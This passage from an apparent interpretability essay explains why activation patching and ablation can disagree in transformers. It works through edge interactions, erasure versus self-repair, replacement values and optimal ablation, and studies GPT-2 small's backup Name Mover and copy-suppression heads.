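With $a = 1$, the clean value is 4. Setting the query to 0, setting the key to 0, and ablating the whole head each give 0, an effect of −4. The two edge scores sum to −8, twice the effect of the whole head, so the interaction is +4. Both scores are correct, since setting either factor to 0 makes the product 0, but we can't say that each edge accounts for half of the effect or all of it.

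If we instead start at $a = 0$ and insert a value of 1, changing the query or the key alone does nothing, but changing both raises $y$ by 4. Pearl's example of a drug that works only alongside aspirin has the same structure. Each of these edges can therefore seem essential when we remove clean information and useless when we restore it.

An interaction can reverse the sign without erasure or a backup. Suppose the replacement comes from another prompt and changes $a$ from 1 to −2. If we replace only the query, it no longer matches the key, and $y$ falls from 4 to −8. Replacing only the key has the same result. Replacing the whole head changes both, so they match again and $y$ rises to 16. Each edge therefore has an effect of −12, while the whole head has an effect of +12. The signs differ because the single-edge tests create a mismatch between query and key that doesn't occur on either prompt.

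The same arithmetic applies to pairs of whole heads. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the study of a network that classifies particle jets, zeroed heads singly and in pairs. For L0H1 in the first layer and L1H3 in the second, the separate effects summed to −3.01 and the joint effect was −2.57, an interaction of +0.44. For L0H2 and L1H3, the sum was −2.23 and the joint effect was −2.25, so these two heads barely interact.

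The paper also reports much larger interactions between heads in the same layer, but these figures look unreliable. Zeroing L0H1 and L0H2 together supposedly worsened performance by 0.73, even though zeroing L0H1 alone worsened it by about 1.5. For all four same-layer pairs, the joint figure matches the figure for one of the two heads alone, which suggests the experiment zeroed only one of them.

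### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues asked what a later component would have to compute to hide an earlier one from ablation completely. Their toy model has an earlier component $x$, which copies a value $u$ from the prompt, and a later component $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad x = u$$

They found two simple functions that keep $y$ unchanged when we set $x$ to 0. The first is erasure:

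$$f(x, u) = -x$$

The second is self-repair:

$$f(x, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 2$, the two cases work out as follows.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $x$, clean run | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of $f$, clean run | −2 | 0 |
| $y$, clean run | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution of $f$ after we ablate $x$ | 0 | 2 |
| $y$ after we ablate $x$ | 0 | 2 |
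| Effect of the direct edge from $x$ | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of the route through $f$ | +2 | +2 |
| Effect of ablating $x$ | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows are identical, so no combination of edge scores and ablations of $x$ can tell the two mechanisms apart. They differ in what $f$ contributes in the clean run. An erasing component is already active in that run and subtracts what $x$ added, so the model gets no net benefit from $x$. A self-repairing component contributes nothing in that run, so the model benefits fully from $x$ until we remove it. The change in $f$ is +2 in both cases, so that change alone can't distinguish them.

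Erasure can work from $x$ alone, but self-repair has to detect that $x$ is wrong and supply $u$ from somewhere else, so the later component needs its own access to the prompt's information. The toy self-repair function is all or nothing, so it overshoots when the replacement removes only part of $x$. If we change $x$ from 2 to 1, $f$ still adds 2, and $y$ rises from 2 to 3.

Real components fall between these extremes. The example with $b = -3a$ is erasure that removes more than the head added, and the example with $b = 2(1 - a)$ is incomplete self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls an erasing component's response to ablation "anti-erasure", because removing the head's contribution also removes the component's subtraction.

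To establish erasure, we have to change the first head and see the second one subtract less. Opposite contributions in the clean run aren't enough. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component, earlier than both, might cause the first head to add to a logit and the second to subtract from it. Ablating the first head would then leave the second unchanged, and the ablation would agree with the direct edge.

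Attention heads, like MLPs, can erase. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit difference in the clean run, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for the lost Name Mover Heads to changes in these two heads.

### Reversals in trained language models

Rushing and Nanda's experiments on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, include real cases where the sign reversed. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They then defined

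$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect of ablating the head and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. The difference is everything except the direct route, which is $E_{\text{later}} + X$ in the terms used here. If a head contributed 0.5 and its removal cost only 0.2, self-repair was 0.3.

When self-repair is greater than what the head contributed, ablating the head raises the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda found that this sometimes happens. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in a model with 410 million parameters, and the results for a single head varied widely from token to token. Some heads that seemed partly compensated on average were overcompensated on individual tokens, so a negative average effect can hide positive effects on many tokens. They chose the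 four heads themselves, so the plots show that these reversals occur but not how common they are.

One of their reversals involved no later head or MLP at all. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input, so the last MLP doesn't see what the last heads add. The only thing that can respond to the removal of a last-layer head is the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

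$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ is the divisor in the clean run and $S'$ is the divisor after ablation. If removing the head makes the divisor smaller, the first term amplifies the logit that the other components have built up. In a model with 160 million parameters, zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head had been contributing positively.

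Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15. With the divisor fixed, removing the head leaves 14.5, so the direct edge has an effect of −0.5. If removing the head also lowers the divisor by 5%, the 14.5 becomes about 15.26, and the whole head has an effect of about +0.26. In general, a 5% fall reverses the sign for any head that supplies less than 5% of the metric. That threshold is 0.75 for a logit of 15 and about 0.18 for a logit difference of 3.56, the average in the indirect object task. Normalisation is therefore more likely to reverse the sign when the metric is a single large logit than when it is a difference between two.

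### Cancellation and missed components

Opposing routes also cause trouble for methods that estimate effects from gradients. Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching, which approximates activation patching for every component at once. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the metric at the clean value:

$$\hat{E} = (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

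The gradient is a sum over all the paths from the component to the output, so the estimate ignores interactions between them. For $y = 4qk$ with $q = k = a$, the slope at $a = 1$ is 8. The estimated effect of changing $a$ to 0 is therefore −8, the sum of the two edge scores, but the actual effect is −4.

A worse error occurs when large routes nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is −5.0 and the later components add +4.5, so the true total is −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the later components' contribution by 10%, the estimated total is −0.05, a tenth of the real effect. If it overestimates by 12%, the estimate is +0.04, which has the wrong sign. A researcher who uses these estimates to choose which components to test properly would skip this one. Real activation patching would give the correct total of −0.5, but wouldn't reveal the two much larger effects that produce it.

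Kramár and colleagues propose a correction that blocks the gradient through one later layer at a time, which is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. If a single layer carries the +4.5, blocking that layer gives an estimate of −5.0, and the average is no longer close to zero.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on individual MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, using two short prompts, one naming Barcelona and Spain and the other naming Beijing and China. To check whether cancellation explained why the plain gradient had missed some neurons, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For the three most serious misses that the correction recovered, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

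A ratio of 12.2 is strong evidence of cancellation. If the effects add, the other routes must have opposed the direct one with an effect at least 11.2 times the size of the total. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. But the ratios don't include signs, so we can't tell whether the total effect of either of the first two neurons was opposite to its direct effect, or in the same direction but much smaller. The effects also add only approximately, because the metric was a log probability.

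This kind of cancellation depended on the pair of prompts, and the correction helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs. A route that almost exactly offsets another for one pair may offset much less of it for the next.

### An apparent reversal in a jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* seems to show a clear sign reversal. The network distinguishes jets produced by top quarks from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons, and its logit difference is positive when it favours "top". The paper reports that head L0H2 has a direct effect of −1.92 but is among the six most important heads under zero ablation. These results could suggest that the head is harmful directly but helpful overall.

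The researchers got the −1.92, though, by running the network on a corrupted jet, inserting the head's output from the clean jet and letting the other components process the corrupted input, so it isn't the score of a direct edge. The paper doesn't describe freezing any other heads. L0H2 is in the first layer, so if the later heads recomputed their outputs, the score includes their responses and measures a total effect.

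The minus sign comes from the way the paper scales its scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The average logit difference was 0.021 for the clean jets and 0.089 for the corrupted ones, so the denominator is −0.068. Multiplying −1.92 by −0.068 gives about +0.13, so inserting L0H2's clean output moved the network slightly towards "top". The paper's totals for pairs of heads imply that zeroing L0H2 alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.73, so zero ablation also indicates that the head normally pushes towards "top".

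The small denominator also makes the effect look large, since a change of 0.13 becomes a score of almost 2. The researchers repeated the experiment by swapping whole jets and got the same pattern of signs, but the denominator was again negative. When they corrupted the jets with random noise instead, the denominator changed sign, and they set those results aside because the scores were no longer comparable.

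Converting the other scores in the same way reveals a disagreement that is not apparent from the paper's labels. Head L0H1 has a score of +4.25, and the paper calls it the primary source of the information that identifies top quarks. Multiplying this score by −0.068 gives −0.29, so inserting the head's clean output moved the network away from "top". But zeroing L0H1 lowers the logit difference by 1.49, so its output normally pushes the network towards "top".

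Different routes may not be the cause of that disagreement either. The patching experiment compared the head's clean output with its output on a corrupted jet, while the ablation experiment compared it with zero. The ablation figure is also an average over top jets only. The patching sample had an average logit difference close to zero, so it probably contained many jets of the other kind, and effects on the two kinds could have cancelled. To test whether routes alone reverse the sign for L0H1, the researchers would need to use the same jets and the same replacement value in both experiments, and freeze the later heads in only one of them.

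## Does the value put in place of the head's output change the answer?

In many published comparisons, like the one for head L0H1 in the jet classifier, patching replaces the head's output with its value on another input, while ablation replaces it with zeros or a mean. If the patching covers one edge and the ablation covers the whole head, the two methods differ in both the route they change and the replacement value.

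### Separating the route from the value

Suppose a head's output is a single number $a$, and a later component $b$ offsets half of its effect:

$$y = 5 + 2a + b, \qquad b = -a$$

On the original prompt, $a = 1$, so $y = 6$. On a matched prompt with the two names swapped, $a = -1$. We can change either the direct edge or the whole head, using either the matched prompt's value or zero.

| Effect on $y$ | Value from the matched prompt | Zero |
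|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | −4 | −2 |
| Whole head | −2 | −1 |

The two numbers in a column differ only because of the route, and the two in a row differ only because of the replacement value. Comparing −4 with −1, which sit diagonally, mixes the two causes. Someone who attributed that whole gap to compensation would conclude that $b$ makes up for three quarters of the head's effect, when it makes up for half.

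The other diagonal is more misleading because its two numbers are equal. Although $b$ offsets half of the effect in both columns, zeroing the direct edge and patching the whole head both give −2, which wrongly suggests that nothing responds to the head's removal.

Results from even closely related replacement values belong in separate columns, because the values can have different effects. Wang and colleagues took their path patching values from single sentences with three unrelated names, and their ablation values from an average over such sentences. If a later component squares its input, replacement values of +1 and −1 each produce 1, but their average, 0, produces 0. A fair comparison also needs the same prompts, metric and patching direction.

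### Whether there is a number, and which number it is

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-2 small that falls within one row of the table. The prompts had the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with another number, often somewhat larger than N.

The researchers replaced one head's output at a time, either with its output on the same sentence containing a different number or with its output after they had added random noise to the embedding of the original number. They call the first method path patching, but it changes every path through the head, so both methods test the whole head.

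Without any intervention, the probability that the model continues with a number is 88.1%.

| Heads replaced | With noise | With a different number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping in a different number preserves the information that the token is a number and changes only which number it is, whereas noise damages both kinds of information.

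The results for all the heads together support this reading. The researchers also measured how far the distribution over numerical answers moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 3.393 with a different number and 0.883 with noise, so a different number changed which number the model gave, while noise mostly changed whether it gave a number.

A formula in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes the difference between replacement values more precise. It splits a head's output into an average over a reference set of prompts and a deviation that depends on the current prompt:

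$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Patching from another prompt $x'$ also keeps $\mu$, but it replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$, so it adds information as well as removing it.

Mean ablation of head 5.6 can have different effects in two papers because $\mu$ depends on the reference set. A mean over prompts that all have a number before the hyphen preserves the information that a number is present, but a mean over ordinary text does not.

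Noise also made more heads look important than a different number did. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that noise and zeros give later heads inputs unlike any they received in training, but say nobody can tell which result is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint, shows that patching and ablation can disagree even in a model where no component responds to any other. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be what component $i$ adds to the final score on prompt $x$, and let the sign of the total score determine the answer. If the patched value comes from a donor prompt and the run is on a receiving prompt, the two interventions change the score by

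$$\text{patching: } \alpha_i(\text{donor}) - \alpha_i(\text{receiver}), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\alpha_i(\text{receiver})$$

Patching measures the contrast between the two prompts, and ablation measures the component's level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

Take a variant of Khemais's example, with two components that each add −0.5 on the receiving prompt and +1.5 on the donor.

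| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | A |
| Receiving prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | B |
| Ablate component 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Patch component 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | A |

Patching either component flips the answer, while ablating either one leaves it unchanged. Ablation has a smaller effect because it changes the component's output from −0.5 to 0, while patching changes it to +1.5. This can look like compensation, but component 2 still contributes −0.5 when component 1 is patched or ablated, and no later component could compensate.

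The reverse can happen too. If a component adds −2 on both prompts, patching it doesn't change the score, while ablating it raises the score by 2. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to behave this way on the number prompts, since they provide the same useful information whichever number appears.

Khemais also tested small transformers trained on a lookup task. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a key whose value the network must give. A marker indicates whether that key is the real one or a code for it. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of tests, but after ablation the network still answered 57% of the receiving prompts correctly.

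This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the worked example. The ablation removed a few estimated directions from the layer's weights instead of zeroing its whole output. Later layers could also respond to the ablation, so compensation may explain some of the gap.

### Noise, matched prompts and the choice of metric

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of ways to corrupt a prompt. On the indirect object task, they corrupted the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name. They then inserted each head's clean output into the corrupted run, so a helpful head should raise the metric. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

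The two kinds of corruption found different heads. With probability as the metric, replacing the name found one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Using noise found no Name Mover Heads and only two S-Inhibition Heads, but it did find one of the two heads that detect repeated names, which replacing the name had missed.

Noise even made one helpful head, 0.10, appear harmful. This head helps with the task by attending from the second mention of the subject to the first, but Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed this attention pattern. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

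The damage extended to later heads. In clean runs, the Name Movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads recovered all of the lost logit difference when the corruption had replaced the name, but only 49% under noise. The noise had therefore disrupted something else that the Name Movers need.

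The choice of which words to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two opening names instead of the second mention of the subject, almost every variant of the experiment detected all three Name Movers. Those heads copy names, so changing which names appear alters their output directly.

A harmful head, 11.10, was also detected with the logit difference but not with probability. When the corruption replaced the name, the probability of the correct name was already down to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible, trying more than one choice of word, and using the logit difference.

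Researchers have since followed this advice only in part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for the main experiments, then repeats them with a mean. *Thinking Sparks!* also uses zero, because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual for a protein model and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it revealed.

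### Optimal ablation

Instead of choosing among zero, a mean and another prompt's output, we can search for the replacement that does the least damage. In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction when the component's output is replaced by $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

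They argue that an ordinary ablation does two kinds of damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce activations that never occurred in training.

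Replacing a component's output with any constant, or with a value drawn at random from another prompt, deletes all the information it carried about the current prompt. If one of these replacements does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The optimal constant does no more damage than any other constant. It also does no more damage than a random replacement does on average, because that average is taken over constants and can't be lower than the minimum.

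Li and Janson compared the replacements on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. The table gives each method's damage relative to optimal ablation for the median component, calculated from the paper's ratios. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components correlates with the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
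|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Another prompt from the task | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

By this argument, about eight ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from the zeros themselves. The optimal constant gives nearly the same results as a counterfactual prompt, and researchers can also use it on tasks that have no good counterfactual. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since included it as an option for finding circuits.

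However, optimal ablation can't settle a disagreement about the sign of an effect. Li and Janson measure how far ablation moves the output from the model's original predictions, and that distance can't be negative. A Name Mover Head, which raises the logit difference, and a head that lowers it therefore both get a positive score.

The best constant can also depend on whether it replaces the head's output along every edge or only one. A constant that does little harm when it replaces the whole head's output may do more along a single edge, because the head's other edges still carry the clean output. To compare an edge with a whole head, a researcher would have to use the same constant for both.

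### Where patching and ablation disagree in recent models

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the same component's output with different values. They used factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", for which GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP layer's output at the last word with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

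Across 500 pairs of prompts, replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt produced a mean squared change in the logit difference 2.31 times as large as replacing it with zeros did. The wrong information therefore did more harm than no information, as in the table at the start of this section. The paper also reports that this layer ranks first of 24 components when outputs are swapped between prompts, but ninth under standard zero ablation. This gap is partly due to scoring, because the layer also ranks first when zero ablation is scored by squared changes.

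The size of the effect, and therefore which component appeared to matter, depended on what the two prompts had in common. Guo and colleagues' score for the first MLP layer was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as "is owned by"). It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation and to 0.172 when they shared the subject. For the attention heads of layer 9, sharing the subject reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation made little difference.

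Guo and colleagues also compared routes while keeping the replacement value fixed. Holding the later attention and MLP layers at their clean outputs removed 82% of the squared change from swapping, so most of the effect passed through those layers.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that patching and ablation disagreed about which layer mattered most in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model has 18 layers with three heads each. On a simple task (multiply two numbers and add a third), patching gave the three head positions similar peak effects of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. Ablation gave one position a much larger peak effect (0.076) than the other two (0.015 and 0.016). For that position, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6.

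These are two different heads, because each layer has its own weights. The patching also restored clean activations, so it tested whether a head was sufficient, while the ablation tested whether it was necessary.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore chose heads using both tests. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed with the number of each symbol. They then looked for a set of heads whose zero ablation removes this change and whose patching reproduces it. The best heads for one test were not quite the best for the other. For three of the four ways of ordering the symbols, the chosen sets reproduced the change better than those from a simpler selection rule, by 8 to 11 percentage points, but removed 2 to 5 points less of it.

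### Where the replacement value matters little

Patching and zero ablation can also agree. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, ranked the heads of 17 language models by how much patching them restored performance on a pattern-completion task, then zeroed them in that order. With 12.5% of the heads zeroed, accuracy was on average 43 percentage points lower than with the same number zeroed at random. This shows that patching finds heads that matter under ablation, but the result compares large groups of heads, so it is only weak evidence about any single head's score.

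Zero and mean ablation gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. This difference was within the variation between runs.

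*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers an explanation. In five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, the effects of zero and mean ablation on grammatical tasks correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models are very close to zero, so the two replacements are almost the same. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The study ablated individual units instead of whole heads, but it suggests that the choice of replacement matters unusually much in GPT-2, the model family used in much of the research on circuits.

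The choice also matters more when researchers replace most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zeros, means and other prompts' outputs gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the components behind a prediction. When the researchers kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with other prompts' outputs. Zeros did better partly because they also removed the components that counteracted the prediction.

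For finding backup heads, the replacement value matters less than which heads are removed together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and calculated the chance that a backup head ranked above a non-backup head, which would be 0.5 under random guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with other prompts' outputs and 0.753 with means. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also missing gave at least 0.941 with every replacement value.

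## What happened when GPT-2 small lost its Name Mover Heads?

Path patching identified three Name Mover Heads as the main direct source of the right answer when GPT-2 small does the indirect object task. Yet the model did almost as well without them. *Copy Suppression* calls this the first known example of self-repair.

### Five heads with large direct effects

Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers by patching each head's edge to the logits, using their usual counterfactual sentences with three unrelated names. They patched only at the prompt's last word, "to", where the model predicts the name.

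Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large effect. They included the three Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two heads that lower the logit difference (10.7 and 11.10), which Wang and colleagues called Negative Name Mover Heads.

An edge score shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers tested the heads' function separately. The more attention a Name Mover gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer. They multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each Name Mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

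When the sign of the two negative heads' output was flipped before it was converted to logits, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. A negative head therefore does the reverse of a Name Mover, attending to a name and lowering that name's logit.

### Removing all three Name Movers

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads that did the same job. They used mean ablation and computed a separate mean for each template, because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which would take the average from 3.56 to about 3.38.

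They then repeated the path patching with the three Name Mover Heads still ablated, to measure each remaining head's direct effect on the logits. Several heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads lowered it less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it.

The second round of path patching showed that other heads' direct effects had changed in the direction that offsets the loss of the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had produced this redundancy. Without the second round, the 5% effect could have suggested that the first round had overstated the Name Movers' importance, because ablating three unimportant heads would also have a small effect.

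### The eight Backup Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues gave the name Backup Name Mover Heads to eight of the heads that helped after the knockout. They chose heads that belonged to no other group in the circuit and whose direct effect was above 2%, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. The eight heads behave quite differently from one another on ordinary runs, before any knockout:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Effect on the names |
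|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | the indirect object | raise the indirect object, like a Name Mover |
| 10.2, 11.9 | both names equally | raise both |
| 11.2 | the first mention of the subject | raises mostly the subject |
| 9.7 | the second mention of the subject | lowers the name it attends to |

The entry for head 9.7 follows the paper's appendix. The main text describes one of the eight heads as copying the subject from its second mention, which would hurt performance on the task.

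Only some of these heads could have changed their outputs in response to the knockout. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so the knockout doesn't change their outputs. If their path patching scores rose, the cause must be the later MLP layers or the final normalisation, both of which Wang and colleagues recomputed. The same applies to the S-Inhibition Heads, which also had a helpful direct effect after the knockout but come before all three Name Movers.

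The other six backup heads, in layers 10 and 11, can change their outputs in response to the knockout. Those in layer 10 can respond only to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, because 10.0 is in the same layer and runs in parallel with them. The label "backup" therefore covers both heads that may have taken over the Name Mover Heads' role and heads that only passed a threshold.

### How copy suppression compensates

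Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why a model would contain such a head by looking at what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

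Head 10.7 does the same thing in the indirect object task, where the repeated word is correct. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 add a prediction of "Mary" to the residual stream at the last word. The query of 10.7 matches this prediction with the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there and lowers the prediction of "Mary". When the Name Movers are removed, the prediction is weaker and 10.7 suppresses it less.

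The paper tested this by patching the edges from the Name Movers to the negative heads, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 11.10 then attended to the indirect object and the subject almost equally, with a difference of 0.0006. Head 10.7 attended to the indirect object only 0.08 more than to the subject. A head that lowers both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference between them, so this explains why the negative heads lost most of their harmful effect.

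Copy suppression doesn't fully explain why head 10.7 became helpful. If the head still attends slightly more to "Mary" than to "John", copy suppression should still make it lower the logit for "Mary" slightly more. Wang and colleagues used a different replacement value and measured the head's effect through the MLPs as well as its own output. Either difference could explain the change of sign.

To find out how much of the compensation came from the negative heads, the paper compared every later head's direct contribution before the knockout, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share for head $c$ is

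$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%, and the paper attributes almost all of this to copy suppression.

The 39% is a share of the net change in the later heads' contributions. Any head whose contribution changed in the opposite direction reduces that net total, which makes the other heads' shares larger. The remaining 61% is also a net figure, so it isn't simply the amount supplied by the eight backup heads.

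### How much of head 10.7 the explanation covers

Most of the evidence for copy suppression comes from ordinary text and concerns head 10.7. On a large sample of web text, the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the model's prediction of that token. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. The part they kept accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

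In the same comparison, the share is 82% for the average change in loss, where increases and decreases can cancel, but 45% for the absolute change. So the explanation captures the head's average usefulness better than its effect on individual tokens.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 has already suppressed the prediction of a word, less of that prediction remains for 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more, so the ablation understates 10.7's direct effect. In the paper's tests on web text, the edge from 10.7 to 11.10 accounted for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss.

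### Why the backup heads respond

When a Name Mover predicts "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit, while the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 attend less to "Mary" and so copy it less. Without the Name Movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise its logit.

*Copy Suppression* inferred the backup heads' behaviour from the model's weights. For 141 names, it combined the matrices that determine what a Name Mover adds to the residual stream with those that determine where a later head attends. When the later head was a backup head, it would tend to attend less to the name the Name Mover had copied than to most of the others.

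It is less clear which part of a Name Mover's output carries this signal. The researchers tested the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary" by removing it from the change they passed into the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded about as much as before, so the signal must be largely in the rest of the output, which the researchers could not interpret.

A test on head 9.9 gave a similar result. The researchers added scaled copies of its output to the later heads' query inputs. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to the indirect object, even when they added only the part in the "Mary" direction. For the backup heads, that part alone did not produce the expected fall in attention. So the mechanism is much better understood for the negative heads than for the backup heads, although even head 10.7 gets slightly more of its preference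 for "Mary" from the other directions.

### Does the compensation depend on the backup heads?

A rise in a head's contribution after a knockout doesn't prove that the model's performance depends on that rise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested for that dependence by preventing the backup heads from responding.

Repeating the knockout with zeros instead of means lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The paper calls these heads dormant, but as a group they already contributed substantially before the knockout.

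The paper then removed the Name Movers again while freezing the eight backup heads at their clean outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the loss. But the backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, and freezing them should have lowered the logit difference by about that much if nothing else had reacted. Other components probably made up for roughly half of that drop.

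The eight heads chosen by Wang and colleagues are also not the most important set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the Name Movers are gone. Freezing the top eight in that ranking caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original eight and 0.27 for a comparable random set, with an uncertainty of 0.37 on the random set's figure. Freezing can't affect heads 9.0 and 9.7, since their outputs never changed, so including them in the original eight may explain part of the difference.

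Another experiment tested whether any equally damaging knockout would make the same heads important. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth and effect on the output. After these knockouts, the ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head only 40% of the time, compared with about 94% after removing the Name Movers, so the response is specific to the heads removed.

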